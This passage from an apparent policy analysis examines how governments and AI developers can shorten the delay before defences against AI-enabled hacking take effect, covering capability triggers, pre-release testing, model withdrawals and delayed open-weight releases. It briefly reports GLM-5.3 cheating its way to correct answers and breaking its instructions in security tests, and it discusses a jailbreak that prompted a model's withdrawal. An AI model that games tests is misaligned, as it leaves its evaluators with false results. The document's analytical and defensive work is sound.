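After a rule-maker publishes a change, each organisation has to find out what is different and which of its systems are affected. Software can do part of this work if the rule-maker publishes the text as structured data. NIST issued both small releases of SP 800-53 through an online reference tool, and it also publishes the catalogue in OSCAL, a format for security controls that compliance software can read. Structured data is useful even for a small release such as 5.2.0, which updated the cross-references in the first control of every family. Somebody comparing two long documents could easily miss such changes.

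The KEV catalog shows what the method can do when the duty is simple. New entries go automatically to the dashboards federal agencies use to monitor their computers, and the software can mark the affected machines without anyone entering the change by hand. CISA describes how this works but does not say how much time it saves. Repairs still take as long as before, and the automatic step works only for systems that an agency has connected to its monitoring tools.

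Many controls are harder to check automatically. A program can check whether a computer has a particular update, but not whether a company's plan for responding to an attack is any good. Rule-makers and auditors risk concentrating on whatever software can measure. They can reduce this risk by marking which controls need human judgement, and by using the time that automation saves to examine those controls more closely.

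NIST also has a pilot project on AI standards, begun in 2025, in which it collects views from outside experts, writes a "zero draft" and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. In an ISO/IEC project, this could save a working group some of the time it spends writing a first draft. The group would still have to persuade national bodies to agree, and members may distrust a text written by one government's agency. NIST's open consultation partly addresses that concern. The national bodies can also rewrite the draft, though that would use up some of the time saved.

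AI models could write first drafts faster, sort public comments and map one standard's controls to another's. Reading the nearly 6,000 comments on NIST's digital identity guidelines must have taken a lot of staff time. Past timelines give a rough limit on the possible savings. Drafting and final changes took 68 of the 82 days spent on Release 5.2.0, so AI could have saved at most 68 days without shortening the comment period. Halving the drafting phase of a European harmonised standard would save about a year and a half out of six years. Even that is optimistic, because members spend much of the phase negotiating disagreements that a faster first draft would not settle.

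AI mapping could also introduce errors that are hard to notice. If a model wrongly treats two controls as equivalent, a company may believe it meets a requirement when it does not, and every company using the same mapping will make the same mistake. Specialists would need to check the proposed mappings, but checking a mapping is faster than writing one from scratch, so the method could still save time.

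### Which stage each method shortens

The evidence is strongest for methods that speed up publication, but only live lists and the browser makers' actions have clearly shortened the time before organisations must comply.

| Method | Stage it shortens | Clearest dated case | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live list | Drafting, approval and most of the transition | Four additions in October 2026, each due in 3 days | Strong on speed; moderate on whether organisations fix flaws sooner |
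| Small release | Drafting and public comment | SP 800-53 Release 5.2.0, 82 days | Strong for small additions; weak for costly new duties |
| Emergency order | Consultation and approval | First pipeline directive, 19 days | Strong on speed; mixed on quality and enforcement |
| Action by browser makers | Approval and transition | Apple's 398-day limit, just over 6 months | Strong, but only where a few firms control access |
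| Expiry or review date | Waiting for a revision to start | Second pipeline directive, rewritten after 12 months | Moderate; industry complaints also played a part |
| Machine-readable rules | Work after publication | KEV entries sent to agency dashboards | Weak on time saved |
| Zero drafts and AI drafting | Drafting | – | Weak; the savings are estimates |

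## Ways to get earlier warning or delay the spread

Rule-makers can also gain time by learning of a new AI hacking ability sooner, so that they can start work earlier, or by trying to delay its spread to attackers. The deadlines in CISA's Directive 26-04 took effect 68 to 97 days too late by the estimate based on GLM-5.3, so either approach would have had to gain more than two months.

### Government access before release

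Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which AI companies give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly did not cover open-weight models as of August. Little is public about how the framework works, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details.

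The framework may be less voluntary than it sounds. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

Thirty days' notice of Mythos Preview would have helped, but not by enough. If CISA had started 30 days earlier and worked at the same speed, its deadlines would have taken effect on 7 November, still 38 to 67 days late. Some organizations also can't make use of notice they have to keep secret. CISA can draft an order in private, but ISO cannot ask national bodies to comment on a threat it is not allowed to describe.

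Tests of closed models already show roughly what open-weight models will be able to do some months later, so the government still gets some warning even though the framework leaves out open-weight models. Leaving them out matters more because the government loses its last chance to check a model before a release that nobody can reverse. Extending the framework might not provide that check, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models and a voluntary American scheme has little influence over them.

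### Published tests

AISI and CAISI also publish test results, which reach people who would never see a confidential briefing, such as committee members and hospital security staff. But for open-weight models, most of these results have been published after the weights were released.

| Open-weight model | Weights released in 2026 | Government assessment | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | CAISI, completed 8 July | 22 days after |
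| Kimi K3 | 27 July | AISI and CAISI, 23 July | 4 days before |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | CAISI, 17 September | 20 days after |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | AISI, 8 December | 34 days after |

The two institutes could test Kimi K3 early because Moonshot ran it as a hosted service for eleven days before publishing the weights. Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, but Axios reports that it limited early access to selected security partners, which may be why CAISI's assessment came later.

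Tests of closed models give much longer notice. AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview on 13 April, 137 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. In April, AISI had not yet told readers how long open-weight models usually take to catch up. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months internally in 2025, but it describes its July study as its first public analysis of the gap. Publishing a lag estimate with each frontier test would take little extra work and would give defenders a rough date to work towards.

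### A response agreed in advance

A test result changes a rule only if rule-makers act on it. CISA issued its directive 58 days after AISI's April evaluation. Rule-makers could shorten that delay by deciding in advance what they will do if a model passes a specified test.

AI developers already apply capability triggers to themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, requires stronger safeguards for a model that crosses a defined threshold. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, jointly produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, from "yellow lines", which are early signs that a developer should strengthen its precautions.

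A government could use a yellow line to decide when to change its patching rules. The table shows a hypothetical trigger based on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network.

| Part | Hypothetical rule |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Any model completes the whole attack in at least 3 of 10 attempts |
| Responsible body | CAISI checks the result within seven days, and CISA must then act |
| Prepared action | CISA issues an order that it has already drafted and discussed with agencies, setting three-day repair deadlines |
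| Transition period | 120 days |
| Way back | CISA suspends the order if the result fails a retest within 60 days |

Mythos Preview completed this attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so the trigger would have gone off on 13 April. CISA would have issued its order by 20 April, 51 days earlier than it did. With the 180-day transition that CISA allowed, the deadlines would still have come 17 to 46 days late. A 120-day transition would have put them in force on 18 August, which is 14 to 43 days early and ten days before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

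Agencies could manage the shorter transition only if they had already done the slow preparation, such as labelling every system that outsiders can reach. CISA could have required this preparation years ago.

The threshold in this example relies on hindsight, since it is exactly Mythos Preview's score. A committee choosing a threshold in 2025 might have set it too high to catch Mythos Preview, or so low that an earlier model triggered it.

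### False alarms and missed ones

Ten attempts are too few for a reliable trigger. If the attempts are independent, the chance of an alarm depends on the model's true success rate as follows.

| True success rate | At least 1 success in 10 | At least 3 in 10 | At least 8 in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 7% | 4% |
| 30% | 97% | 62% | 94% |

A model that succeeds 30% of the time would fail to set off the hypothetical trigger in 38% of tests. Lowering the threshold to one success would catch almost every such model, but it would also catch most models that succeed only 10% of the time. Running 40 attempts instead of 10 would distinguish the two much better. AISI estimates that a run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so at that price the 30 extra attempts would cost around $2,550, very little compared with the cost of an unnecessary government order.

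Running more attempts does not help if the model cheats. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions. CAISI would have to read the records of successful attempts as well as count them.

A trigger can also miss a dangerous model if it is based on the wrong skill. On ExploitBench, which measures exploit building, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), close to Mythos Preview's 57.2. But GLM-5.3 did much worse on Irregular's long scenarios, so a trigger based only on long attacks might have missed it. A trigger that responds to either kind of test would reduce this risk but cause more false alarms.

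Test results also become outdated quickly. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 on ExploitBench, and CAISI finished assessing it on 8 July. Five weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high. Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the new model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during further training. A trigger therefore requires testing every major release, including new versions of old models.

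Tse and colleagues argue that triggers should be set more cautiously for open-weight models, because the developer cannot add protections later. If the hypothetical trigger required only one success from an open-weight model, Kimi K3 would have set it off four days before its weights came out.

The right threshold also depends on the prepared action. A false alarm about patching would mean some overtime for agency staff, and CISA could withdraw the order. An order to replace an encryption algorithm would be much harder to undo, so it should require stronger evidence.

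### What Project Glasswing achieved

The best evidence on whether Project Glasswing helped defenders comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which studies publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The paper compares how disclosures changed after the launch at 13 firms with access to Mythos Preview and at firms without it. The 13 firms were Anthropic, its eleven launch partners and IBM, which joined in May.

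| Comparison group | Number of firms | Period | Extra growth in Glasswing firms' disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms | 267 | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% |
| Chinese and Russian firms | 276 | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% |
| Large firms from elsewhere | 26 | October 2025 to May 2026 | About 40% |

The Chinese firms are the main comparison group because Anthropic's terms barred them throughout. Compared with them, each Glasswing firm disclosed about 36 more vulnerabilities a month, on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the firms were not just reporting trivial bugs.

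The 40% figure is statistically weaker and covers only the first two months after the launch. Mosk stopped that comparison in May because Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organisations on 2 June, without naming them. The effect relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, at roughly 30% and 70%, so the two comparisons conflict less than they appear to.

Anthropic chose the firms, and Chinese companies disclose flaws under different rules, which require vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restrict what they may share abroad. Those rules date from 2021, however, and Mosk found no sign that disclosure in China changed around the launch. He also repeated the test as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect, so the result is less likely to reflect an older difference between the groups.

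The extra flaws did not seem to slow repairs. Mosk looked at how long vendors took to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to their users.

These figures cover only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. The 13 firms' extra disclosures came to about 470 a month, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic's partners had found, so a large backlog of undisclosed flaws could be building up. Mosk also could not see whether users installed the fixes.

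There is no clear evidence yet that Glasswing reduced attacks. The share of the firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the 26 other large firms, so the share probably fell because the firms disclosed many flaws that attackers were not using. Any benefit may take longer to appear, since most of the zero-days attackers used in those months were probably developed before the launch.

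Some of the benefit reached other firms. After the launch, outside researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies.

The restriction also created a gap between countries. Mosk concludes that Glasswing firms roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed, relative to the excluded Chinese and Russian firms. He compares Anthropic's private decision to an export control. The decision also affects people outside China and Russia, because someone in Germany with a Chinese router depends on its manufacturer to find the flaws.

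### A forced withdrawal and a voluntary delay

Governments and developers can also withhold a model temporarily. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate those users from the rest, so it switched off both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

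*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) says the reported cause of the order was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Somebody had essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. After CAISI tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong", the government lifted the order on conditions that included reporting malicious activity.

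The withdrawal probably delayed attackers very little. It may have interrupted attempts to distil the two models, but attackers could still use other models. GLM-5.2's weights came out four days after the withdrawal began. The 19 days would have been more useful if the government had also pushed people to install fixes.

Z.ai voluntarily delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. A researcher at Concordia AI said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The delay set a precedent, though the researcher's comment is not fully independent because Concordia AI and Z.ai have worked together.

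Z.ai used the delay to add protections. It screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only on Z.ai's own service, and the company acknowledged that its control would end when it published the weights. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, which could help maintainers even after the delay ended.

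Organisations take a median of 43 days to fix flaws known to be exploited, so a two-week delay is short. It is less clear whether a longer delay would have prevented much harm. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, but attacks that use downloaded weights are hard to trace.

### A model of who is delayed

Withholding an AI model helps only if it delays attackers more than it hampers defenders. Commey models this mathematically, defining social welfare as the benefits of access minus the harm from attacks and any lasting losses. The analysis treats well-resourced attackers, opportunistic attackers and ordinary defenders separately.

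If a developer withholds its model and a group finds an adequate substitute at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that the group still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Immediate release would have increased the group's expected access at that date by the same amount. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so release would add more to the defenders' access. For opportunistic criminals with almost no other source, release would add nearly the full capability.

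Commey compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Immediate open-weight release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for selected defenders, then public release | 31.3% |
| Permanently controlled access | 18.3% |
| Immediate open-weight release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the arguments instead of estimating them from data, so these shares are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. In the baseline, early access for defenders does slightly better than safeguarded release. The results mainly show that no policy is best under all plausible assumptions.

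The model is more useful for judging a head start. Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders put protection in place, λ the rate at which well-resourced attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the early-access period. The chance that a defender finishes before both the attackers and the public release is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

As a rough illustration from the 2026 figures, assume that defenders take a median of 43 days to complete a repair and that attackers take an average of 143 days to get comparable AI hacking ability, the time from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3. If no public release is planned, as in Glasswing, a defender finishes in time in about 70% of cases. If public release is delayed by two weeks, as with Z.ai, the share falls to about 19%. Both percentages are probably too high, because the 43 days leave out unfinished repairs and the time needed to find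 flaws and write fixes.

A long delay helps little if defenders are slow. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year head start then succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would barely raise that rate.

Commey's distinction between three quantities also explains why the lag between two releases cannot serve as a countdown.

| Quantity | What it measures | Example from 2026 |
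|---|---|---|
| Release-date lag | Time between the releases of two comparable models | 143 days from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 |
| Substitution time | Time until a particular group can use an adequate model from any source | Much shorter for the intruders who reached Mythos Preview through a vendor; longer for a small gang without suitable chips |
| Deployed protection | Time until a defence is running on the systems that need it | 244 days to Directive 26-04's repair deadlines |

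### Can defenders afford to wait?

The model supports a serious objection to withholding AI systems. A foreign intelligence agency has several ways around a restriction, while a hospital or a volunteer maintainer usually has to wait for somebody to provide a system. If the agency already has an equivalent, withholding takes a tool away from defenders without weakening the agency. Safeguards can have the same effect, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on its systems.

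But when Commey accounts for the time each side takes to start using a released model, immediate release with safeguards is better than early access for defenders only if defenders start using the model faster than attackers do. The repair times measured so far suggest that most defenders don't. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI told TechCrunch that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

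Early access can also help people who never receive the model. If Microsoft uses it to find and fix a flaw in Windows, a hospital benefits once it installs the update. This is a good reason to give early access to the makers of widely used software. But early access does not help users of software whose makers are excluded, or staff who need a model themselves to investigate an attack in progress. Commey suggests giving those staff a vetted model on their own systems or a monitored emergency mode on a hosted service.

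Developers could also delay a release until defenders reach a milestone, rather than until a fixed date. Z.ai, for example, could have waited until maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws its models had found. A company under commercial pressure would still need a final deadline, because a few unresponsive maintainers could otherwise block a release indefinitely.

### Capability outside the model

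Restricting one model can leave much of the relevant hacking ability unrestricted. Riegler and colleagues argue that this ability comes from the model and its harness together. They cite a benchmark of 89 tasks on which the same model solved between 20% and 80%, depending on the harness. An attacker with a good harness may therefore need only an older, unrestricted model.

This is a strong argument against relying on model restrictions alone, but a weaker one against using them at all. Riegler and colleagues call such restrictions necessary but not sufficient. A better model also makes the same harness more dangerous. The value of restricting a model depends on how much it adds to what attackers can already do with public models and good tools.

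After the June withdrawal, Anthropic proposed a scale for making that comparison. It scores a jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how much capability it adds, how broad the gain is, and how easily people could find and use it. A jailbreak scores zero if a public tool could produce an equivalent result in a similar harness and a reasonable time. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale before June, they could have tested the company's claim about other public models before switching anything off. A body such as CAISI would need to check the scores, because a company should not be the only judge of jailbreaks of its own models.

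Riegler and colleagues also want harness builders to assess the complete system if they control it and can foresee what it will do. EU law does not clearly cover these builders. This duty could work for companies that sell security tools, but criminals who build their own would ignore it.

### Allies without access

A restriction can weaken the defences of friendly countries as well as hostile ones. In June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning or any contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. The paper argues that most countries cannot solve this by building their own frontier models, because two countries control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running them. A country whose defenders rely on an American model would be most exposed if they lost access during an attack.

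*Sovereign by necessity?* describes this danger as a future one, because basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins. It recommends that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, keep open-weight models as a fallback, pool resources with their neighbours and continue to invest in ordinary security. Open-weight models are weaker than the best closed models, but no foreign government can switch off a copy that a country already holds.

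The United States could reduce the problem by exempting named defenders in allied countries when it withdraws a model, or by giving them notice beforehand. Notice would also give attackers with access more time to use the model, so an exemption, with checks on who is using the account, would usually be better in an emergency. Governments would have to agree on the list of exempt defenders beforehand so that a developer could apply it at once.
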